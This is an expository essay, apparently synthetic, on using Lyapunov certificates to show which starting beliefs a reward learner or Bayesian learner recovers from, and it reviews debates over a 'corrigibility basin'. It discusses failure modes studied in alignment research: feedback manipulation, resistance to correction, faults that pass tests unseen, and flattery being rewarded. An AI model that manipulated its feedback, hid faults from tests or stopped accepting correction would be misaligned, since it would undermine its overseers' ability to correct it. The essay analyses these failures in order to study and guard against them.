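# Certifying which starting beliefs a reward learner will recover from

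## What it means for a reward learner to recover from a wrong start

Reward learning methods let a machine infer what people want from their feedback, so that no programmer has to specify the goal in advance. The machine starts with a numerical guess, usually a function that scores outcomes, and revises it as feedback arrives. Robots that adapt to a user's corrections work this way. So do many of the language models behind chatbots, which developers train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The initial guess may be badly wrong, and careless or hostile feedback may later make a good guess worse.

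Whether the guess then returns to the correct values depends on where it is and on the rule that revises it. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines stable, has methods for proving that a process returns to its target from a whole set of starting points at once. To use them on a reward learner, we have to define the process and its target, and both are less obvious than they are for a pendulum.

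### How feedback becomes a reward estimate

The most familiar kind of feedback is a comparison, in which a person sees two answers, or two stretches of robot behaviour, and picks the better one. The standard statistical model of these choices, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that each option has a hidden reward r and that the person picks A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time, and if A's reward is higher by 2, the person picks A about 88% of the time. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method for language models. Engineers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single score, then adjust the network until the score differences make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

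Corrections give the learner similar information. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that carries a cup across a table while its user pushes the arm away from a pitcher. A common learning rule compares the position the arm reached under the push with the position it would have reached without it, then changes the robot's guess about the reward so that the corrected position scores higher.

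In both cases the guess is a list of numbers, the reward estimate θ. The correct values are θ*, and the error is e = θ − θ*. In the simplest case the reward is linear, r = θ·φ, where φ lists measurable features of an outcome, such as the cup's distance from the pitcher. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this form for language models too, where φ is the output of a trained network with its last layer removed.

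### The estimate as a moving point

A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines, perhaps up to chance, the state that follows. Control engineers usually have the robot's arm in mind as the thing that moves. Mehta and colleagues apply the idea to the robot's learning, so that what moves is the estimate:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α·g(θₜ, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the person's action at step t, α is the step size, and g gives the direction and length of the revision (in their version it also depends on the physical situation and the robot's own action). The whole formula is the learning rule. Some learners hold probabilities over many hypotheses instead of a single guess, and revise them by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the feedback under that hypothesis. For these learners, the state is the full list of probabilities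 and the starting point is the prior. Separate theorems establish which priors lead such a learner to the truth.

An equilibrium is an estimate that the learning rule, on average, leaves unchanged. A good learning rule has one at θ*, but may have others. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the process converges to it. Writers on AI alignment usually call this a "basin of attraction". Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024), in *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, note that engineers often use an inner approximation, which is a smaller set guaranteed to lie within the region. Every starting point in this set therefore converges to the equilibrium, though some points outside it may converge too.

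The usual tool for finding such a set is a Lyapunov function, a generalisation of energy. A damped pendulum loses energy until it hangs still, so we can tell where it will end up without solving its equations of motion. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path in the region considered. A level set of V consists of all points where V is at most some number c. If V falls throughout a bounded level set, no path can leave it, since leaving would require V to rise. Every path that starts inside therefore converges to the equilibrium. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the exact conditions for this result. A function V with these properties is a certificate because checking them proves recovery from every point in the set, including points nobody has simulated.

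For the robot arm, Mehta and colleagues take V to be the squared error ‖e‖². V falls in a step exactly when α²‖g‖² + 2α(e·g) < 0, that is, when the revision points towards θ* and does not overshoot it by too much. They call the set of human actions that meet this condition a basin of attraction. This set consists of inputs at one moment, unlike the basin just defined, which consists of starting estimates.

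Their condition depends on ‖θ − θ*‖², which nobody can evaluate while the robot is running because θ* is what the robot has to learn. A pendulum does not pose this difficulty. Mehta and colleagues address it before deployment by sampling possible values of θ* from a prior. A proof would have to cover every value that θ* might take, not only the sampled ones.

### An invented example

Suppose that the estimate is a single number and that its error changes, on average, according to

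ė = −e + e³

where ė is the rate of change of e. The equation is a textbook one, which Tedrake analyses, but the reading of it as a reward learner is invented for illustration. Factor the right-hand side as −e(1 − e²). The person corrects in proportion to the error, and 1 − e² measures how well the learning rule interprets the correction. Near the truth this factor is close to 1 and the rule works as intended. As the error grows, the robot's behaviour strays further from anything the person had in mind, and the rule extracts less from each correction. Beyond an error of 1 the factor turns negative: the rule takes each correction for its opposite, and honest feedback makes things worse.

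The function V = e² changes at the rate 2e·ė = −2e²(1 − e²), which is negative whenever e is nonzero and between −1 and 1. So every set V ≤ c with c below 1 is a certified set of starts. For example, e shrinks toward 0 from a start at 0.9 but grows from a start at 1.1.

- From e = 0.9, ė = −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171. V begins at 0.81 and falls. The equation has an exact solution, by which the error drops to 0.1 after about 3.0 units of time and goes on shrinking towards zero.
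- From e = 1.1, ė = −1.1 + 1.331 = +0.231. V begins at 1.21 and rises, ever faster. In the exact solution the error becomes infinite after about 0.88 units of time. A real system would hit some limit on its parameters first and stay there.

The points e = 1 and e = −1 are also equilibria, but they are unstable, since an estimate slightly off either point moves away from it. The region of attraction is exactly the open interval from −1 to 1. It stays the same if the learner moves in separate steps, eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + α(−eₜ + eₜ³), with any step size α below 2.

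In this one-dimensional example, the level sets of e² fill the whole region of attraction, but in several dimensions a poorly shaped V may certify only a small part of that region. The sign of −2e²(1 − e²) is also easy to check by eye. With many variables the check needs a computer, and for polynomials one standard method is to write the relevant expressions as sums of squares.

### A bad start, a bad spell and bad feedback without end

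A designer might worry about three situations. The learner may start with wrong beliefs. It may start well, then receive a burst of bad feedback from a careless user or an attacker before the feedback becomes sound again. Or the bad feedback may continue indefinitely, mixed with the good.

Recovery from a wrong start and recovery from a burst are the same mathematical question. What happens after a burst ends depends on the learner's state at that point, not on how the learner reached it. If a burst drives the error in the example from 0 to 0.9, the learner recovers. A slightly longer burst that drives it to 1.1 does permanent damage, even though all later feedback is honest.

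This equivalence holds only if the state includes everything the learner carries forward. Many systems keep all past comparisons and refit the estimate to the whole collection. In these systems, a burst continues to affect the estimate after the attacker leaves, because the bad comparisons stay in the data and good ones can only dilute them. The state must then include the stored data, or a summary of it, as well as θ.

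Bad feedback that continues requires a different kind of guarantee. A constant disturbance moves the equilibrium, so the error generally never reaches zero. The guarantee instead bounds the final error by a function of the size of the disturbance, a property control theorists call input-to-state stability.

### When every start recovers

For one important class of learners the question of starting points has a trivial answer. Let the reward be linear and let people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. For each comparison i, let xᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus the features of the rejected one. The learner looks for the θ that minimises the logistic loss, averaged over all n comparisons

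ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(θ·xᵢ)

The matrix of second derivatives of this loss is (1/n) Σ σ′(θ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ. Since σ′ is always positive, the loss never curves downwards in any direction. It is therefore convex, so an estimate can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global minimum.

Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, state the conditions under which the bowl-shaped loss has one finite lowest point. The xᵢ must span the space, and no θ may fit every choice perfectly. The second condition is needed because if people were unanimous about every pair, larger and larger rewards would always fit better and the estimate would grow without limit. When both conditions hold, gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill on the loss, converges from any start as long as the step size is below 2/L, where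 L is the greatest curvature of the loss. The squared distance to the lowest point then serves as a Lyapunov function on the whole space, which is therefore the region of attraction.

With larger steps, convergence can depend on the starting point. Let λ be the greatest curvature at the lowest point. Any step size below 2/λ gives convergence from nearby starts, and 2/λ can be far greater than 2/L. Suppose that 100 people compare the same two options, whose features differ by a vector of length 1, and 99 agree. The best estimate of the reward difference is ln 99, about 4.6; 2/L is 8, while 2/λ is about 202. Meng and colleagues used a few examples of enormous size to construct datasets on which step sizes below 2/λ lead to the lowest point from some starts and into an endless cycle from others. In a follow-up, *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) proved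 that with one parameter and examples of equal size, every start converges at any step size below 2/λ, which covers the case of the 100 people. With more parameters, cycles can occur even when all examples have equal size, though the known cases use very lopsided data. Taking smaller steps prevents these cycles.

The lowest point of the loss is only the best fit to a finite sample. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on its distance from θ* that shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons, so four times the data halves the bound. They measure this distance with a matrix Σ built from the differences xᵢ, which makes "informative" precise by giving more weight to directions in which the compared options differ more, and none to directions in which they never differ. A machine can have a small error by this measure and still choose badly. In a four-action problem that Zhu and colleagues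 describe, a machine that takes the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it receives, because the data hardly cover some of the actions.

### When the start matters

The convex result rests on several assumptions, and starting beliefs regain their importance as these give way.

Convexity is the first property to be lost when the whole network is trained, because the loss may then have many local minima. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features, but acknowledge that InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons, allowed the features to be trained further. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contains a proof that, given enough comparisons, a reward estimate computed from a language model's internal representations approaches the true reward up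 to an added constant. The theorem describes how the fitted estimate improves with data, not how training proceeds from different starting points.

The loss above also takes the comparisons as given, but many learners generate their own. A language model that learns from judgements of its current answers gets no information about answers it never produces. Its data are belief-dependent, meaning that they depend on what the learner currently believes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can keep a learner from recovering for a very long time. TheAI method it analyses is online direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's answer probabilities directly and so holds its reward estimate implicitly in them. The proof uses a problem with just two possible answers and a starting model that hardly ever gives the better one. With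 constant probability, every model in the sequence stays at least 1/8 short of the best achievable score for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the starting model. This is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only six at β = 0.05, so the theorem guarantees a long delay only when the penalty is weak.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, reached a more hopeful result for a version that collects a large batch of comparisons in each round. Let R bound the distance between the starting parameters and the correct parameters θ*. If each batch exceeds a threshold set by how well models within distance R of the target cover the target's answers, then with high probability every round moves the estimate into a smaller ball around θ*, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number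 of rounds. The nested balls play much the same role as the level sets of a Lyapunov function. However, the threshold can grow exponentially with R, so in the worst case doubling R squares the number of comparisons needed per round. Together, the two results show that in these models a bad start does not change what the learner converges to, but can make the number of comparisons it needs impractically large.

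Both theorems assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under misspecification, none of the learner's hypotheses describes how the feedback is really produced, and the first effect is to move the equilibrium away from θ*. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three answers A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People notice some differences more easily than others, and their log-odds in favour of the better answer are ε for A over B and for A over C, but 5ε for B over C, where ε is small. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted scores, with C set at zero, are about 2.67ε for A and 3.33ε for B, so the learner ranks B first. The loss is still convex, and every start leads to this same wrong ranking. Xing also found cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between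 the answers of two language models. No single reward function can reproduce these patterns, and sampling noise does not fully explain them.

In a misspecified model, the result also depends on which comparisons people make. Xing's formula ranks A first again if people compare B with C less than a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the same sensitivity in DPO, where the relative frequency of the pairs determines whether the learner ends up with the desired reward or its opposite, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the learner's current beliefs determine which pairs people see, its starting beliefs can therefore affect its final ones, even though the loss for any fixed set of pairs has only one minimum. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) considers a machine that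 acts while it learns and can steer the feedback towards a reward that is easy to earn. As a remedy, it proposes an "uninfluenceable" learning process, where the learned reward depends only on the environment and is outside the machine's control.

In the last case, the learner gives the truth a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so the probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the truth starts at only 1 in 1,000 and each piece of feedback is twice as likely under the truth as under its one rival, ten pieces bring it past even odds. A designer who leaves the right kind of reward function out of the list of candidates in effect gives it a prior of zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies machines in that position by dropping the usual assumption that the machine has the correct formula for the human's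 reward and lacks only the value of a parameter.

### Why the target is a set

So far θ* has been a single point, but comparisons do not determine a unique one. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves each difference r(A) − r(B) unchanged, so rewards of 1 and 0 for two answers predict the same choices as rewards of 5 and 4. With such a learner, some effect of the starting point always remains, because each comparison raises one reward and lowers the other by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. If the rewards start at 10 and 0 and the true difference is 1, they settle at 5.5 and 4.5. The squared distance to (1, 0) is then about 40, even though the learner has learned everything it could from the feedback.

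Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends for several kinds of feedback. Two reward functions are equivalent for a given kind of feedback if they would produce the same data, even in unlimited quantity. For example, if the feedback consists of comparisons between complete runs of behaviour, one can assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s, provided that all starting situations get the same number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Over a complete run, the additions cancel except for a constant that is the same for every run, so no comparison can detect them. If people make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency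 of mistakes reveals how large the differences in value are. Comparisons without mistakes reveal only the order of the options, so they cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by two.

The target of recovery is therefore a set of equivalent reward functions. One can pick a representative, as Zhu and colleagues do when they require the entries of θ to sum to zero, or use the squared distance from θ to the nearest member of the set as V. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) similarly uses a measure of distance that may be zero between different reward functions. Lyapunov's method needs little change, because a theorem of LaSalle, which Tedrake presents, gives convergence to a set instead of a point.

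How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on what the reward is used for. By the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use, such as the same best behaviour. Most kinds of feedback meet this criterion while the environment stays the same, but can fail it when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a learner infers rewards from demonstrations in one environment and the machine then acts in another, the demonstrations may place no constraint on the expected rewards of actions whose consequences differ between the two. In that case, a certificate of convergence to the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations would be valid but would give no assurance about those actions.

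## The argument that near-correct values correct themselves, and the objections

A certificate is worth looking for only if the correct values have a region of attraction of useful size. The best-known reason to expect such a region comes from *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), a prose essay with no learning rule or Lyapunov function. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls his reasoning "not at all formal". But the essay does describe a mechanism by which errors might shrink, and its critics describe ways the mechanism could fail. Anyone who attempts a proof has to take a position on the mechanism and each of these objections.

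### Why a rough estimate might be enough

Christiano broadly defines an AI system as corrigible if it helps the people in charge find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He uses "overseer" for the person whose preferences count.

Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent starts with a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences, its successors inherit the distortion and may add errors of their own. A corrigible agent behaves differently, for the following reasons:

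1. The agent acts on an imperfect estimate of what the overseer wants.
2. Even a poor estimate can include the fact that the overseer would like the estimate to get better.
3. The agent therefore accepts corrections and, if it helps to build a successor, tries to give it a better estimate than its own.
4. The successor has the same reason to improve, so the error shrinks from one generation to the next.

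The argument depends mostly on the second step, which allows an agent to be badly wrong about, for example, how people want their cities built, as long as it is right about their wish to correct it. Christiano thinks this wish is easy to predict, because an agent needs no detailed model of people to see that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such optimism, suggested that these judgements only seem easy to humans. Christiano answers that recognising a described plan as misleading is objectively easier than inventing a deceptive plan. He compares a series of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps are not dangerous as they would be on a balance beam.

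He also concedes that some changes that look small in the space of possible minds would still move an agent out of the ravine, so designers have to build agents whose likely successors stay inside it. His argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and he sets aside whether the agent's predictions remain reliable elsewhere.

Christiano's argument is also limited to reward learners that keep wanting correction whatever their current estimate θ, so it does not cover every learner with a small error e. Suppose that an agent has inferred the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means of serving them. A slight difference between its inference and what the overseer would conclude on reflection then makes the two adversaries. Christiano says this can happen in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a machine treats a person's reward as unknown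 and infers it from what the person does. He regards misspecification in such a machine as inevitable.

### Extending the argument to value learning

A value learner is a system designed to treat human values as something it still has to learn, and people have long expected such a system to converge on them. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), Roger Dearnaley makes the bolder claim that any sufficiently capable agent whose goals are close enough to human values will become a value learner, even if nobody designed it as one, because it can work out that it should. The agent needs to understand that fallible people made its goals, that they would want its goals to match theirs, and that any mismatch is a design fault. It must also put their wishes before its own.

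From these points, Dearnaley infers that the region of starting values that would correct themselves is moderately large. On this view, missing it would take a gross mistake, like leaving the wings off an aircraft, rather than a small one, like leaving a fastener loose. An agent with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly start outside the region, but nobody intends to build one.

A short description may still be hard to instil. The first three of Dearnaley's points are beliefs, which GPT-4 could already state when Dearnaley asked it, but the fourth is a motive. This difference was central to a long dispute in the comments on *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (Barnett, 2023). Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, which gives developers a usable specification of human values to train with. Yudkowsky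 replied that he had always expected a capable system to predict human judgements, and that the hard part was shaping what it prefers. Barnett agreed that a specification does not make a system care about it. On either view, an agent's ability to recite Dearnaley's four points is weak evidence that it is inside the region.

In a more detailed sequel, Dearnaley lists three requirements for convergence. First, the agent must remain willing to change its goals for as long as they differ noticeably from human values. It cannot use its present goals to decide whether to change them, since any change will always look worse by that standard. Second, the agent must aim the changes at human values, which requires it to know that people would want this and to care. Third, repeated changes must bring the agent closer to human values overall, without taking it outside the region of convergence along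 the way. Dearnaley expects this to take a difficult research project, so the agent and the people helping it need considerable ability as well as good intentions.

The last requirement is what a proof would have to establish, so it cannot be a premise. The other two do not imply it, because a willing and well-meaning agent may misread the evidence so badly that each revision makes its goals worse.

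Dearnaley also notes that a history can count as "corrected" and still be terrible, such as one in which AI systems wipe out humanity, later recognise the mistake and recreate us. Convergence concerns only where a path ends, so to rule out such a history, a designer would need a separate proof that the path never enters certain states.

### When the overseer's own values are distorted

Wei Dai, in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), raises the same problem about the overseer. If people can be wrong about their own values, then an overseer also has a distorted copy of the right preferences. People may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes in new situations, for instance when they read messages that an AI has optimised to persuade.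 A perfectly corrigible system would approach whatever values such an overseer has.

Calling the result safe requires assuming that the human and the AI together have a region of attraction around the overseer's true values. Dai points out that this assumption undermines the case for corrigibility in particular. If the pair can start with distorted values and still end up with the right ones, then other approaches may recover from errors equally well, including ambitious value learning, which tries to learn the right values outright.

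One commenter guessed that a broad region does exist for builders who are careful enough, though it is "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions". The commenter was imagining a system that works out values roughly as humans do, by looking for mistakes in its own reasoning. If it starts with sound ways of thinking, it may remove mistakes faster than it makes new ones, and so recover from many wrong opinions about particular values. It would have much less room for error in the ways of thinking themselves. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated that the equivalent of three full-time people were studying these questions in connection with AI risk, and called that estimate generous. Without more care, he wrote, a good outcome would depend on the region happening to be thick in every dimension.

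Another reply was that distorted values are an existential problem only if they become permanent. A corrigible system leaves them open to change, whereas a value learner might make its best guess permanent. Dai disagreed, arguing that an overseer who does not want to hear counterarguments can use a corrigible system to make bad values permanent. With a value learner, people might at least inspect what it has learned about how they want their values to change, and notice that something is wrong.

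Another commenter thought it would be astonishing if several generations of people and an AI shaping each other could lead to only one stable arrangement. People shape the AI through their corrections, and the AI shapes the society in which the next generation grows up. Each step might look reasonable to the people alive at the time, yet different series of steps could end in different stable arrangements, including some that people today would rightly reject. People in any stable arrangement have stopped asking for changes, so the lack of complaints cannot show that the values are correct.

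### When the tests stop finding faults

Dai's learner reaches its target, but the target is wrong. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen worries instead that the learner stops short of the target and nobody can tell. Gillen sees the supposed pull towards corrigibility as ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a fault, understand it and design a fix. This process depends on visible faults, so it stops when the tests no longer find any, even if faults remain.

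He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it in. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix, but the customer needs a ship that will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. To promise that, the builder has to calculate the effects of waves, salt and rust, and cannot just fix what went wrong on the lake. The storm corresponds to an AI that has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Developers test its predecessors before any of this has happened.

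Gillen argues that present training methods make the problem worse. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but when the behaviour disappears, the developers don't know whether they removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. Some of his examples of hidden faults come from human psychology. A person may behave well out of habit, then examine the habit and drop it. Another may seek an imagined mentor's approval only on matters where the mentor knows more, so the mentor's influence fades as the person learns. An AI with faults like these could sincerely want to help its developers and still fail to warn them, because it too can only speculate about conditions it has not met.

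Gillen also sets out the case for iterating anyway. Its defenders accept that some errors will escape every test, but propose to improve each part of the process. Better tools for reading a network's internals would expose some faults that never show in behaviour, and a better understanding of training would make fixes more reliable. Gillen agrees that every fault caught would improve the odds, but he expects the gains to level off soon after the visible faults are gone, and thinks developers should then estimate the remaining risk before they go ahead. He estimates that the intended corrigibility is almost certain not to survive. He reached this estimate by imagining design faults that would pass every available test, and admits that this method can exaggerate the danger because it rewards inventiveness.

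One commenter asked why there could be no middle ground, where the AI begins to meet the new conditions, notices a problem in itself and reports it. Gillen answered that most of his examples are closer to all-or-nothing, because people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice it at once. The commenter replied that habits take a long time to change and that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen agreed that religion was a decent analogy and said he did not want to claim a strict dilemma. He still held that such changes happen in many ways and are hard to catch, often because they are fast. There might therefore be a period in which correction still works, but neither side had evidence of how long it would last.

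Commenting on Gillen's post, Dearnaley wrote that the argument described a familiar safety engineering problem. He gave the example of a shipbuilder, who can go to sea for half an hour on a calm day, return to study the measurements, then go a little further. He also expected a more capable AI to do more of the correction itself, and argued that an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule never stops being correctable. Thirty bits of evidence against its view, or odds of about a billion to one, should make it look for a hypothesis it had missed. Gillen replied that such an agent accepts correction only while it is uncertain. He worries about errors that an agent would still endorse after reflection.

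Bayes' rule never adds a hypothesis, so Dearnaley's agent needs a second mechanism to generate new ones, and a proof would have to cover that mechanism too. He also claims that a Bayesian's next revision is as likely to lower confidence as to raise it, but only the average change has to be zero, and that average is taken over the learner's own probabilities. If a learner is 99% sure of a wrong value, its expected confidence after the next revision is therefore still about 99%.

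### Large redesigns and half-learned values

The ravine picture assumes that a designer can improve a system in modest steps. Max Harms, who proposes to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, shares much of Christiano's optimism. He argues that an almost corrigible system will help its creators make it fully corrigible. But he doubts that a small change to a mind always makes a small difference to its corrigibility, or that small changes are always enough to achieve the desired improvement. If neural networks could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, for example, the remaining improvement would require a different architecture and an almost entirely new mind. Harms expects his own method to involve deliberate, sometimes large redesigns, and sees a big chance that one of them would land outside the region.

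A commenter replied that developers would just have to be careful to land inside the region again, and that the small updates of ordinary training might be enough. Another asked how anyone could tell whether a system was inside. The first commenter was uncertain too. If flattery earns slightly more reward than honest deference, small updates could gradually lead a system out of the region.

In a separate exchange on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that an AI with half of human values is under no extra pressure to acquire the other half. If developers want an AI to value diamonds and it comes to value carbon, nothing pushes it towards valuing diamonds in particular. An agent with half the abilities it needs, by contrast, has a reason to want the others. A second contributor replied that training does supply this pressure. If a system learns never to lie, training will penalise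 it for telling the truth to a Nazi looking for someone to harm, and it will learn the exception. Training corrects finer errors as behaviour improves, much as a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk.

The first contributor describes what an agent's partial values do by themselves, and the second describes what a trainer does to them. The second process works only where the trainer sees the mistake, so it is open to Gillen's objection. Christiano's argument relies on one value in particular, the wish to be corrected, and does not require the agent to have learned half of human values or the trainer to see everything. An agent that has learned half of human values may have no reason to seek the rest unless that half includes this wish.

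### The debate in the terms of a proof

Proving any of these claims requires specifying what changes over time, where it should end up, what moves it, and what may interfere.

| Argument | State | Equilibrium | Learning rule | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The agent's estimate and its wish for correction | The overseer's preferences | Each agent improves itself or its successor | Drift between generations |
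| Dearnaley | The agent's goals and knowledge | Human values | The agent's own research into those values | Errors in the research |
| Dai | The AI's estimate and the overseer's present values | The overseer's true values | The AI follows the overseer, who reflects | Persuasion, ideology, unfamiliar situations |
| Gillen | Visible and hidden faults | A system with neither | Developers fix the faults that tests reveal | New conditions after testing |
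| Harms | The whole design, including its architecture | A fully corrigible design | People redesign the system | Redesigns that miss their aim |
| Half-learned values | The values acquired so far | The complete set | Training, or the agent's own revisions | Missing or wrong feedback |

Some invented numbers can illustrate the ravine. Suppose each generation of a system multiplies the size of its error by 0.8 and then adds a new error of at most w, and that this holds only while the total error is at most 1. A system that starts within this limit stays within it if 0.8 + w ≤ 1, so w can be at most 0.2. With w = 0.1, the error ends up at or below about 0.5. On the balance beam, nothing shrinks the error, so ten additions of 0.1 can bring a system that starts with no error to the limit. A certificate could settle whether the error stays within the limit for far more complicated rules, once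 somebody has justified the equivalents of 0.8 and 1.

Harms's large redesign is a single big disturbance. In the same example, a system with an error of 0.3 can recover from a jump of up to 0.7 in the wrong direction. A certificate could state this margin, but developers could use it only if they knew how far a given redesign can move the error. Harms argues that a small change to the design may not guarantee a small change in the error, so the dispute is about the model.

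For Dai's objection, let h be the values that the overseer holds now and θ* the true ones, and suppose that

θ̇ = −(θ − h) and ḣ = −k(h − θ*)

The AI's estimate θ moves towards the overseer's present values, which move towards the true values θ* at a rate k. If k is positive, both reach θ* from any starting point, as a quadratic Lyapunov function proves. If k is zero, the AI settles on the overseer's mistaken values, and if k is negative, it follows the overseer away from θ*. Each case is easy to prove. Dai and his commenters in effect disagree about the sign of k, which depends on what people are like.

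A certificate could be more useful for testing the suggestion that the region is thick in some directions and thin in others, because the method is designed to find the shape of such a set. If the region extends 10 units in one direction but only 0.1 in another, a ball centred on the equilibrium and contained in the region can have a radius of at most 0.1. A long, narrow level set could cover much more of the region. If there are several equilibria, a certificate can show which starting beliefs lead to a given one, but not whether that equilibrium deserves approval.

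A simple model of Gillen's objection treats the error as a pair (a, b), where tests reveal a but miss b. If every round of fixes halves a and leaves b unchanged, then V = a² provably falls toward zero from every start, but the proof puts no bound on b. Skalse and colleagues found the same gap in learning from demonstrations. The size of b in a real system, and whether it becomes visible slowly enough for anyone to act, depend on facts outside the proof. A commenter on Gillen's post suggested that optimists may think the lake is much like the ocean, so that a ship built to twice the necessary strength would be safe. A certificate can guarantee such a margin against every disturbance up to a stated size, but the builder still has to know how large the disturbances will be.

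## Theorems on which prior beliefs lead a Bayesian learner to the truth

The informal arguments about corrigibility don't specify how the agent updates its beliefs. A Bayesian learner uses Bayes' rule, and statisticians and economists have proved where beliefs end up under it. Their learners are mostly sellers who don't know the demand for a product or workers who overrate themselves, but the proofs don't depend on what the hypotheses are about, so the results also apply to a machine whose hypotheses are possible human values.

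### Data that do not depend on beliefs

Suppose the feedback does not depend on the learner's beliefs, as when a company collects all its comparisons before training starts. Each piece of feedback is then an independent draw from one fixed distribution. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the conditions under which beliefs concentrate on the truth, a property called posterior consistency. The true distribution must be among the hypotheses, and the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of it.

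The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If feedback y has true probability p(y) and a hypothesis gives it probability q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence is zero if the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise. It measures how much evidence against the hypothesis an average piece of feedback supplies. With a finite list of hypotheses, the condition on the prior only requires that the truth have nonzero probability. With infinitely many parameters, the condition is much harder to meet. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a prior can give positive probability to the distributions near every distribution, under a looser measure of closeness, and still give zero probability to those within a small KL divergence of the truth, in which case Bayes' rule cannot recover the truth.

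Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses, beliefs still settle, but on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the chance of heads. The learner becomes certain of 0.6, whose divergence is about 0.020, against 0.087 for the next closest, 0.3. The prior affects only how long this takes. If the learner starts with one chance in a million on 0.6 and the rest on 0.3, each flip moves the log-odds towards 0.6 by 0.067 on average, so the two become equally probable after about 207 flips.

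Every prior with full support (one that gives each hypothesis some probability) therefore lies in the region of attraction of 0.6, the wrong hypothesis. Reward learners face the same problem. Maximum-likelihood fitting and Bayes' rule pick out the same hypothesis in this setting, so a Bayesian who assumed the Bradley-Terry model would also end up ranking the second-best answer first in Xing's three-answer example.

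If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose again that the coin is fair, and that the learner considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail triples the odds in favour of 0.25, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. A learner that starts with even odds becomes more than 99% sure of 0.75 when heads lead by five, and equally sure of 0.25 when tails lead by five. With any prior that gives both hypotheses some probability, the learner will keep swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other forever.

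A more cautious learner avoids this. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that moves only a fraction γ of the way from the current belief to the Bayesian one. The fraction shrinks as data accumulate, for example as 1/n. From every prior with full support, the learner's overall prediction converges to the best mixture of its hypotheses. With the fair coin, the learner ends up giving 0.25 and 0.75 equal probability, so it correctly gives heads a probability of one half. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, in effect the KL divergence between the truth and this prediction, which the average motion of the beliefs lowers whatever the truth is. Bervoets and colleagues also had to show that beliefs do not get stuck at other resting points, where some of the hypotheses needed for the best mixture have lost all their probability.

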